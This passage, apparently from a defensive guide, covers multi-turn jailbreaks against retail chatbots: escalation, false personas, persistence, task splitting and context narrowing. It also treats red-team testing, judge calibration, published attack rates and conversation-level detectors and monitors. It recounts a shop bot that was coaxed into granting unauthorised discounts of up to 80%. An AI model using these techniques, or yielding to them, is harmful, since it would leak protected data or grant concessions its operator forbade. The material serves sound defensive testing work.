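These counts describe what the researchers assembled and don't measure how often working bots are attacked. The mix of attack types depends heavily on how a set is assembled. In the same researchers' test set, 469 of the 5,856 attacks, or 8%, are context-narrowing conversations, because the researchers generated extra examples of types that existing collections lacked.

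Li, Han and colleagues (2024) built an earlier collection for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* by hiring experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, and letting them choose their own methods. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes in a chat window per forbidden behaviour. If an attempt only partly succeeded, another red teamer started afresh. Human reviewers and a language model checked most of the claimed successes. The collection, called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, about five per conversation.

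About 92% of the successful attacks on the main set of behaviours took more than one turn. The attackers didn't have to try a single message first, so the figure describes how they worked rather than how many turns were necessary. MHJ also leaves out failed attempts, and its targets were mostly research defences built on one small model. Each conversation is labelled only with its main tactic, even where the attacker combined several. Many conversations in Hu and colleagues' table probably combine tactics under one label too, since a persona can introduce an escalation and a refusal can interrupt it.

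### Gradual escalation

The best-known escalation attack is Crescendo. *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft, first described it in April 2024 and appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. The attacker opens with a general question related to their aim. Each later request refers to the model's last reply and goes slightly further, and the attacker's messages contain little or nothing forbidden. The kettle chat about discounts has this structure.

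Russinovich and colleagues compare the method to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the attack's gradual steps well, but it doesn't show that anything similar happens inside a language model. A plainer explanation is that the model continues a text, and after several replies that comply with the user's requests, another such reply is the more likely continuation.

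The evidence of an attack is in the direction of the conversation, as the requests become more specific and move towards something the policy protects. The user's messages refer to earlier content with words like "that one" or "it", and the bot's replies come closer to the forbidden item before any user message names it. The number of turns varies widely. Hu and colleagues' gradual escalations run from 6 to 34 turns, while Sheta and Masoudi's successful attacks averaged about three user messages. A detector that waits for a long conversation would miss the short attacks, and one that reads only the last few turns of a long attack may find only a small step.

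Editing a message can also remove part of the trace. When a model refused a question during the original manual tests, the researchers usually edited the question and sent it again, which many chat windows allow. The finished conversation then shows no refusal. A shop that lets customers edit their messages should therefore keep the replaced versions in its log and give them to the detector.

### A respectable frame

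In the largest category, the user gives the bot a reason to treat the request as legitimate. Hu and colleagues include personas, such as a journalist doing research, academic or historical settings, and fictional or hypothetical scenarios. A customer of the shop might say at the start that she trains new cashiers and needs realistic practice material. Ten minutes later, she asks for a sample receipt with every field completed, including the staff code.

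The frame works because the same request is sometimes legitimate. Someone does train the shop's cashiers, and the bot can't check whether this customer is that person. The customer also needs to make the claim only once. The claim is still in the model's context when the receipt request arrives, but a filter that checks one message at a time gets only the request for a sample receipt.

A detector can look for a claim about identity or purpose that the bot can't verify, followed by requests that would be improper without it. One test is to remove the claim and check whether the policy would still allow the reply. If it wouldn't, the reply depends entirely on the unverified claim, and the shop should require a login instead. A stated profession alone is weak evidence of an attack, since many honest people explain why they are asking.

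### Persistence after a refusal

Some attackers openly ask for what they want and, when refused, ask again from another angle. Hu and colleagues mention bureaucratic wording, hypothetical settings and emotional appeals. The attacker needs only one success. Suppose the shop's bot wrongly grants 5% of the rephrasings of a forbidden request, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a bot that has just refused may refuse similar wording again, but an adaptive attacker also learns from each refusal which wording to drop.

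This pattern leaves the clearest trace if the log keeps refusals. A detector can easily find a refusal and compare the messages after it with the request that caused it. Several rewordings of the same request, each with a new justification, are good grounds for an alarm.

But honest customers also rephrase questions that the bot wrongly refused, as in the oven-timer chat, and they will probably sound annoyed. Detectors even confuse thanks with the turns that follow a refusal in an attack, so Hu and colleagues added 390 short, harmless chats with polite follow-ups to their test set.

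### A task in harmless-looking parts

In an escalation, the bot usually gives the forbidden content in one reply near the end. When the attacker splits the task into separate questions, the bot may never give it all in a single reply. Suppose the shop builds its staff codes from a branch abbreviation, the season and the year. A customer asks how retailers usually construct such codes, what the abbreviation on her receipt stands for, and when the summer season starts. She can then put the code together herself, and an output filter that searches for it finds nothing because no reply contains it.

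*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one way to divide a task so that this happens. A general capability is often neutral, and the request becomes harmful only when someone adds particular values, such as a name or an address. The attacker therefore puts the capability and the values in separate subtasks. The researchers used a language model to split 253 harmful tasks for software agents into three to nine subtasks each, with an average of six. To check that the subtasks looked benign, they had three guard models judge each subtask without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. A single-message filter on a deployed chatbot judges messages under much the same conditions.

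The parts of a split task can come in almost any order, and none needs to be more specific than the one before, so a detector that looks only for escalation may miss them. Unrelated requests between the parts make them even harder to connect. In one portion of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request, with a probability of one half, into each gap between the harmful task's parts. The remaining signal is that the replies together supply all the components of something the policy protects. To find it, a detector needs a description of the protected thing and a memory of every relevant reply, including replies in other sessions if the attacker spreads the parts across several.

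### One late message

Two of the rarer categories depend on the end of the conversation. In one, sudden insertion, the user chats harmlessly for a long time and then sends one openly hostile message. A single-message filter is as likely to catch that message there as anywhere else, but detectors that pool evidence from the whole chat can miss it. If nineteen messages score 0.05 and one scores 0.90, the average is about 0.09, well below the shop's threshold. The attack leaves a sharp break in topic or tone, and the remedy is to keep the single-message filter running alongside any whole-conversation detector.

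In context narrowing, by contrast, the last message is as mild as the ones before it. The user gets most of the material from the bot in a general discussion and then asks for the same content in another form. For example, a customer might spend several turns learning which complaints the shop refunds without requiring a return, and then ask for "all that as a checklist, with the wording that works best". The result would be a guide to getting refunds for goods that were never broken.

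A detector can recognise a short message that refers back to earlier ones and asks for a new format, but people make ordinary requests for summaries in the same way. To tell an attack from a summary request, the detector has to assess what the reply would let the customer do.

### When an honest customer looks like an attacker

Each of these traces also occurs in innocent conversations. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to look for eleven cues of manipulation before it answers, including gradual escalation, task splitting, claims of authority and the exploitation of earlier refusals. In multi-turn attacks, the model flagged at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero throughout, but the ordinary dialogues the researchers collected for training weren't about sensitive subjects. A worried customer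 who asks increasingly pointed questions about something the shop protects would be a harder test.

Miah and colleagues generated hard negatives for training, which are harmless conversations that resemble attacks. They took 600 questions that sound sensitive but should be answered, and wrote up to three earlier exchanges that escalate towards each one. Before deciding how to respond, their model writes out an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.

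Both readings fit most of the discount chat about equally well. A customer whose kettle is late may reasonably wonder what compensation she can get, and when the bot lists a staff discount, she may ask about it out of curiosity. Even her last request could be innocent, since the bot has just drafted an email granting her the discount. The shop's policy requires the bot to withhold the code on either reading, but suspending her account depends on what she intended, which the log doesn't show.

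A small UK business seems to have faced this problem in February 2026. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a Reddit post by the owner, whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. By the owner's account, the only one available, a customer spent an hour persuading the bot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. The news site dev.ua reports that the discount rose from 25% to 80%, on an order worth £8,000. The bot also produced a coupon code. When the checkout rejected it, the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the money.

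The conversation had the structure of an escalation, in which each concession became the starting point for the next request. It was also haggling, which is legal and, in many shops, expected. Hinojosa argues that the business should be bound by its bot's promises, because a customer can't tell which ones the business has authorised. If a written rule had barred the bot from offering discounts, its first offer of 25% would already have broken that rule, whether the customer was deceiving the bot or bargaining with it.

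## Testing a bot against multi-turn attacks

The UK owner found out from a customer's order what the chatbot would concede. An operator can find out earlier by having people or programs play the dishonest customer. The kitchen shop would attack a copy of its whole system, including the classifier, filters, instructions and tools, because testing the language model alone would leave out the layers it had added. It would put an invented staff code in the instructions and connect the payment tool to a dummy account, so that a successful attack would not expose a real code or move real money.

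### A policy that settles each case

The test starts with the written policy. Each objective should be a result that the policy forbids and a reviewer can confirm from the logs, such as "the bot writes out the staff code" or "the bot starts a refund on another customer's order".

Badly chosen objectives inflate the success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests that an earlier comparison of jailbreak methods had treated as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken the relevant policy. A high success rate without any attack is the warning sign. In the earlier comparison, plain requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model.

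Each objective also needs a harmless counterpart, because a bot that refuses everything would pass a test made only of attacks. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such pairs for a simulated retail support agent with a written policy, 33 software tools and a customer database. In one scenario, the customer tries to get a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required approval. In the harmless version, the customer wants the refund on a gift card already linked to the account. The agent fails an attack task if it uses a forbidden tool, or if the final state of the database differs from what correct handling would have produced. Because of the database check, an agent also fails if it resists the attack but then refuses the legitimate request that follows.

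The researchers also combine the results from both kinds of task into one score, in which a bot gets credit for refusing an attack in proportion to its success on the matching harmless tasks. Suppose one version of the shop's bot refuses 95% of attacks but completes only 60% of the harmless tasks, while another refuses 85% and completes 95%. If these rates hold in every scenario, the first scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the second 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. The second is more useful, but it fails to refuse three times as many attacks, so the shop should look at both rates before choosing.

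### Attackers who respond to the bot

A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it only tests the bot against attacks its author thought of. If the bot answers the third message in an unexpected way, the fourth may no longer make sense, and the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Scripts also become less useful over time. The shop can adjust its bot until it refuses every message in the script but still gives the code to a customer who words the request differently.

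In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had let almost no attacks succeed in their original tests, and chose and tuned an attack for each. Some attacks came from programs that proposed inputs, scored the results and revised the inputs. Others came from people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand to rule out inputs that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

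Few of a shop's customers have that much computing power or patience, and the researchers note that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. But a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of how the defence will perform against someone who has studied it.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in 100%. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical tester would beat the program. The shop could run an automated attacker against the bot after every change and have a few people spend an afternoon attacking it before a launch. The automated attacker would usually be another language model given an objective, a persona and instructions to adapt to the bot's replies.

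The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) describes a simulated customer who knows the policy and plans how to get around it, for example by leaving out a detail that would disqualify the request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues hid the policy, the instructions and the tools from their attacker, which is closer to the position of a stranger using the chatbot. An informed attacker will probably find more weaknesses in the same time, and real attackers can read much of a shop's refund policy on its website.

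The failure rate rose by a further 17.01%, averaged over six models, when the simulated customer in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' test first completed an unrelated harmless task. Some test conversations should therefore begin with an ordinary task, such as changing a delivery date.

### Turns and retries

A test needs a budget: how many messages the attacker may send in a conversation, how often they may rewrite a refused message, and how many times they may start again. Every extra try helps the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

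P(K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

The earlier example used this formula. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 tries and 95% after 59.

The formula applies to one objective at a time. Attacks on two bots can have the same average success rate on a single try but very different rates over repeated tries. For example, each try at any objective might have a 5% chance of succeeding against bot A, while against bot B every try succeeds for one objective in twenty and fails for the rest.

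| Tries per objective | Objectives achieved against bot A | Objectives achieved against bot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

Bot B has one serious weakness that the shop can look for and repair, while Bot A has a small weakness everywhere. A test with one try per objective can't distinguish them. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. At most settings, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

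Unequal budgets can also make one attack look stronger than another. *MT-JailBench* tested five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 objectives, first with the settings from the original papers, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most 10. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that can start again from a new angle, fell from 64.8% to 30.8%, while Crescendo's rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), changing the budget reversed the ranking of two attacks. One trailed the other by 32% to 64%, but led by 66% to 16% when both could collect at most five replies per objective.

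The shop should publish the attack success rate along with the limits on the tester's attempts, preferably for several sets of limits. One set might allow ten user turns per conversation, three rewrites of any refused message and five fresh conversations per objective.

### Retries or context

Researchers disagree about what a high multi-turn success rate measures, because a conversation gives the attacker several chances. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 35% of single-turn attempts and 86% of five-turn conversations, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and adaptation. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, so the context may still have helped, but comparing one attempt with five can't show that it did.

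There is good evidence that repeating a request without changing it is an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests mentioned above to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. With a similar number of tries, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. However, the two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests from another collection on a model from the same family. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%.

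Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested whether an attack needs the earlier messages in its conversation. They credit the question to *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) by Yang, Lee and colleagues, which compared conversations with repeated single-turn tries. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a language model to help write 1,500 five-message scripts, then sent the last message of each both alone and after the other four. The scripts were fixed, so the attacker never rewrote a refused message. These are the success rates for five of the seven models they tested.

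| Model | Illegal activities: last message alone | With conversation | Offensive content: last message alone | With conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retries can't plausibly explain the first pair of figures for GPT-4o Mini. At 0.7% per try, an attacker would need about 58 independent tries to reach 33.5%, but each script had only five messages. The history made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it made offensive content slightly harder to get from GPT-4o. These are older models, so the table is better evidence that the effect of context varies than of how large the effect is in current bots.

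*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that identical content could produce different outcomes depending on how the attacker structured it. The Crescendo swearword test and Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements inside the model also suggest that context plays a role.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found evidence for both sides. They took successful attack conversations, removed the earliest user messages, and sent the rest in a new chat, where the model wrote fresh replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. In attacks with only two messages, the second message alone worked more than half the time.

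The attacker may still have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones. Each shortened version was also another attempt, so some may have succeeded by luck. Even so, many turns in these attacks appear to have been part of the search for a working approach and to have had little effect on the model.

The shop can answer this question for its own bot by running a control. For each objective, the tester writes a single message that states the whole request and sends it as many times as the bot replied in the conversation. The last message of the kettle chat would not work as the control, because "fill in the blank" is meaningless without the earlier messages. If the control succeeds as often as the conversation, the shop should concentrate on limiting repeated attempts. If the conversation succeeds more often, the shop needs safeguards that take the conversation history into account.

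### Checking the judge

The judge is the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. For the shop's firmest rules, simple software can do most of the judging by searching replies for the invented code and checking the payment log. A person or a language model has to judge the rest, such as whether the bot promised a discount or spelled out the code in words.

A poor judge can make the results meaningless. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. A judge that assessed whether the reply was a specific and convincing answer put it at 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. In *MT-JailBench*, the success rate of one multi-turn attack on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three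 judges had to agree. Requiring agreement can also reject real successes, so the lower figure isn't necessarily correct.

To calibrate a judge, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) did this for four judges on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, though Gao didn't tune the models' instructions, and larger models may do much better. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the small models' correct verdicts. A shop's bot that apologises and then gives out the staff code might therefore pass the test.

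Once the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let r be the judge's recall on successful attacks and f its false-positive rate on failed ones. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

R = rα + f(1 − α), which gives α = (R − f) / (r − f).

With r = 0.90, f = 0.05 and a reported rate of 14%, the true rate is about 10.6%. If no attack had succeeded, the reported rate would still have been 5%. Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, but this leaves out the successes the judge missed.

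Retries also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, 20 tries per objective would produce at least one false success for 64% of the objectives that the bot defended perfectly. A person should therefore read every reported success and a sample of the failures.

The calibration may not carry over to another bot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's replies did worse on other models' replies, and that adversarial prompts could distort replies in ways that affected the judges. The shop should label a new sample whenever it changes the model or the method of attack.

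### Reporting by attack pattern

An overall rate can hide a serious weakness to one kind of attack, so the shop should report escalation, false identities, persistence and its other patterns separately. Each rate needs a unit and an interval. For a success rate p measured on n independent conversations, the usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 6 of 40 persistence attacks succeed, the rate is 15%, give or take 11 percentage points. The shop can't conclude that persistence works better than another pattern that succeeded in 4 of 40. The formula is also unreliable when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width even though a bot with a true rate of 7% would withstand all 40 attacks about one time in twenty.

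### Cisco's tests of closed models

The networking and security company Cisco has run two of the larger published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. One of them, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with automated attacks of both kinds. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86% against a small Google model (Computer Weekly, *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*) to 92.78% against Mistral Large-2. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

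In May 2026, Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* extended the comparison to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The two tests could give quite different results, as they did for these eight models.

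| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
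| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones. Conley and Chang did not test why, but part of the reason may be that the two tests used different attack techniques. The single-turn prompts included templates such as impersonation and soft paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacks followed conversational strategies. The differences in the table therefore don't isolate the effect of multiple turns.

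The two Grok entries are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the model works through a request before answering, and its multi-turn failure rate was 44.83 percentage points lower. This is one comparison on one model, so reasoning may not help others as much. But an operator who switches it off to save time or money should repeat the whole test.

The choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of model. Across all models, the average success rate ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo-style escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each of the five strategies, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points. Results by subject are much less reliable because most combinations of model and subject had only five attacks, so each attack changes the rate by 20 points.

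The multi-turn rates are hard to interpret because they are per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If every conversation had that average number, the 11.16% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations contained a successful attack, depending on whether the successes were concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many.

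It also makes the intervals too narrow. If the attacks and conversations were split equally among the models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. GPT-5.4's rate would then have a margin of error of 3.9 points if the attacks were independent, but 8.6 points if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. The wider margin hardly affects a gap of 55 points, but several models near the bottom of the ranking are within 2 points of each other.

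Cisco also has a commercial interest in the finding that models need extra protection. Conley and Chang relied on the success labels from the company's own process without judging the replies again. They deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong. Most importantly for an operator, they tested the models without the instructions, filters and other controls of a finished product. A shop can use the results to help choose a model, but not to estimate how often its own bot will fail.

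Conley and Chang recommend reviewing any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models exceed that gap, including the three Nova models, so the rule detects a difference between the two tests but doesn't identify the less safe models.

### Products with their safeguards on

Published tests of finished products are scarcer and usually smaller. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) tested the web chat products of Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral. It avoided their programming interfaces because these often let customers weaken or disable the safety filters. This made the test more realistic, but it had to be run by hand and used only 12 requests. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found little earlier work on attacking layered safeguards and built an open-source set of layers to study. This gave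 them access that an outsider testing a commercial product lacks.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers got past restrictions in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This is evidence that such failures were possible in those products, but not of how common they were. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest figure in Cisco's May study. That figure covered all subjects and came from Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for the three products.

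An operator testing its own bot can log what every layer did at every turn, which these outsiders can't do. If an attack fails, the shop can check whether the input filter blocked it, the model refused or the payment software rejected the transfer. It can then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the test. If switching off a layer makes no difference, that layer may be redundant, or the attacker may not have tried anything that the other layers would miss.

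A new safeguard needs the same test, with an attacker who can adapt to it. On the simulated retail agent, the two defences that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried reduced the failure rate by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average. They did not consistently improve the score that also counts harmless tasks.

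## Detectors that score the conversation so far

A conversation-level detector updates its score after each turn, using the earlier turns or a compressed record of them. The simplest kind keeps the chatbot's existing single-message filter and calculates the conversation's score from the filter's scores for individual messages.

### Arithmetic on single-message scores

In the kettle example, one customer was trying to get the staff code, and the filter scored that customer's six messages 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. The shop could combine these scores by taking the highest, the mean or the running sum. The table also includes the worried customer from the same example and a longer harmless chat.

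| Conversation | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer after the staff code, 6 messages | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Worried customer, 6 messages | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Harmless chat, 15 messages scoring 0.04 each | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The maximum message score catches nothing that the single-message filter misses, and the mean is even lower. An alarm set to go off when the scores sum to 0.60 does so at the attacker's sixth message, in time to block the reply containing the code. But it also goes off at the worried customer's sixth message and the harmless chat's fifteenth.

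*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that the average of a conversation's message scores can't exceed a threshold that every message stays below, even if later messages get more weight. Someone who sends twenty equally suspicious messages gets the same average as someone who sends only one of them.

The sum can be corrected for length. CUSUM, a statistical method for detecting a change in a series of measurements, adds up only the amount by which each score s exceeds a normal level k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

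Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

With k = 0.07, the harmless chat's score stays at zero however long the chat lasts. The two kettle customers' final scores are 0.30 and 0.26, still too close to separate them reliably. The filter never recorded which code the blank in the email stood for, and its scores can't be used to work that out.

Corll's formula starts from the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that matched a suspicious pattern. It also adds bonuses for matching several kinds of pattern, for rising scores and for sending nearly the same message repeatedly. The system blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 get a total of 0.95, whereas an average would give 0.5. In a test, the formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations.

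These figures probably overstate the formula's performance, because Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences extracted to fit four of the formula's pattern categories. The formula detected none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks used innocuous language. It is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.400 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks then just reached the threshold.

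The formula works only if the filter scores ordinary messages at exactly zero. The shop's filter gives every message at least a small score, so every message would count as a match. Both kettle customers would get 0.20 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.85, including the bonus for rising scores, and the system would block both. The formula is much better suited to detecting attackers who openly repeat a refused request than those who escalate politely.

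In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) combined measures of how far a chat had drifted from its opening subject, how much sensitive detail it had accumulated and whether the bot was refusing less often. With fixed weights, the combined score reached an AUROC of only about 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

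Mishra and colleagues also found that conversation length can distort tests of such detectors. In one public collection, every attack had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so counting messages was enough to get a perfect AUROC of 1.0. They built a new benchmark in which attacks and harmless conversations had the same length.

### Encoding turns and comparing them

Hu and colleagues' detector uses the text of both sides of the conversation instead of scores. It first labels each turn as the user's or the bot's, cuts it to 256 tokens, and encodes it separately. The encoder, a pretrained network with 278 million parameters, returns a vector for every token and one summary vector for the whole turn.

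A second, smaller network then compares the summaries through attention, which updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others. Training determines which vectors get large weights. The network also receives each turn's position and speaker, so it can represent, for example, that a request came after a refusal. Each of its four layers compares the summaries with each other and then with the individual tokens of all the turns, which lets the network recover a word that a summary does not preserve clearly.

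Finally, the network combines the results into one vector and uses softmax to convert it to the probability of an attack, just as an intent classifier computes the probabilities of its labels.

In the kettle chat, such a network could connect "fill in the blank" with the draft email in the bot's fifth reply, and that email with the word "staff" in the bot's third reply. Its input contains the text needed to make these connections, but it may not learn to make them in training.

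Joining all the turns into one long text would preserve the same information but take more computation. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so 24 turns of 256 tokens make 6,144 tokens and 6,144², or about 37.7 million, pairs per layer. Encoding the turns separately needs 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second network adds roughly 154,000 pairs per layer, nearly all of them between summaries and tokens. The saving applies only to attention, because the rest of the encoder's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens either way. Encoding turns separately also lets an operator store the encoded turns and encode only the new one each time.

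Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Without the comparison with individual tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Mean of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as a monitor | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
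| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three analyses | 37.0% | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is with the version that averaged the summaries. Both used the same kind of encoder, so the 16.5-point gap in recall comes from how they combined the turns. Averaging vectors dilutes a few suspicious turns, much as averaging scores does. Compared with the version that used individual tokens, the improvement was mainly in fewer false alarms.

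The hierarchical detector's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. The detector was trained on nearly 100,000 conversations that the same researchers had collected and labelled, while Opus, a general-purpose model, was not. The researchers work for Zscaler, a cloud security company, and generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks themselves. They removed test conversations that shared certain passages with the training set, but generated attacks can still resemble one another in style.

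The test also didn't compare the detector with a model that had the same training and read the whole conversation as one text. The baseline called "concatenation" is the Llama model that read only the latest four turns, so it would miss most slow escalations. But the same Llama model did hardly any better with the whole conversation, so access to the history isn't enough if the model doesn't recognise the escalation.

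The false-positive rate of 2.8% is an average over mostly ordinary chats. About 15% of the harmless test conversations were generated hard negatives. If all of the roughly 230 false alarms came from those, their false-positive rate would be about 19%. The actual rate is probably lower, but a shop whose customers often ask about discounts and refunds should measure it on such conversations.

The detector also keeps only the latest 24 turns, usually 12 from each side. If a customer claims in her first message to be training cashiers and asks for a completed receipt in her fourteenth, the claim is no longer in the detector's input, though it may still be in the bot's. The shop could keep unverified claims in a separate record, and split long messages into several turns so that the 256-token limit doesn't cut off their endings.

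The figures measure one decision near the end of each conversation, with the bot's last reply removed. They don't show how many alarms would have come before the first harmful reply.

### Monitoring the accumulated requests

A language model can judge the conversation without special training. In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed monitors for attacks that split a task into harmless-looking parts. After each request, the monitor receives all the requests so far and estimates the probability that together they serve a harmful goal. For the shop, the operator would write the monitor's instructions, send it the customer's messages after each turn, and raise an alarm when its estimate exceeds a threshold.

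Pramod and colleagues tested prompts from that work and several alternatives on simulated software agents. The harmful tasks had a median of seven parts. The results below are for Google's open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with recall measured at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC | Recall | First alarm in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
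| All user requests and tool results | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

The harm window starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the user's overall goal. Reading the accumulated conversation raised recall by about 16 to 17 points, but most first alarms came before the window started.

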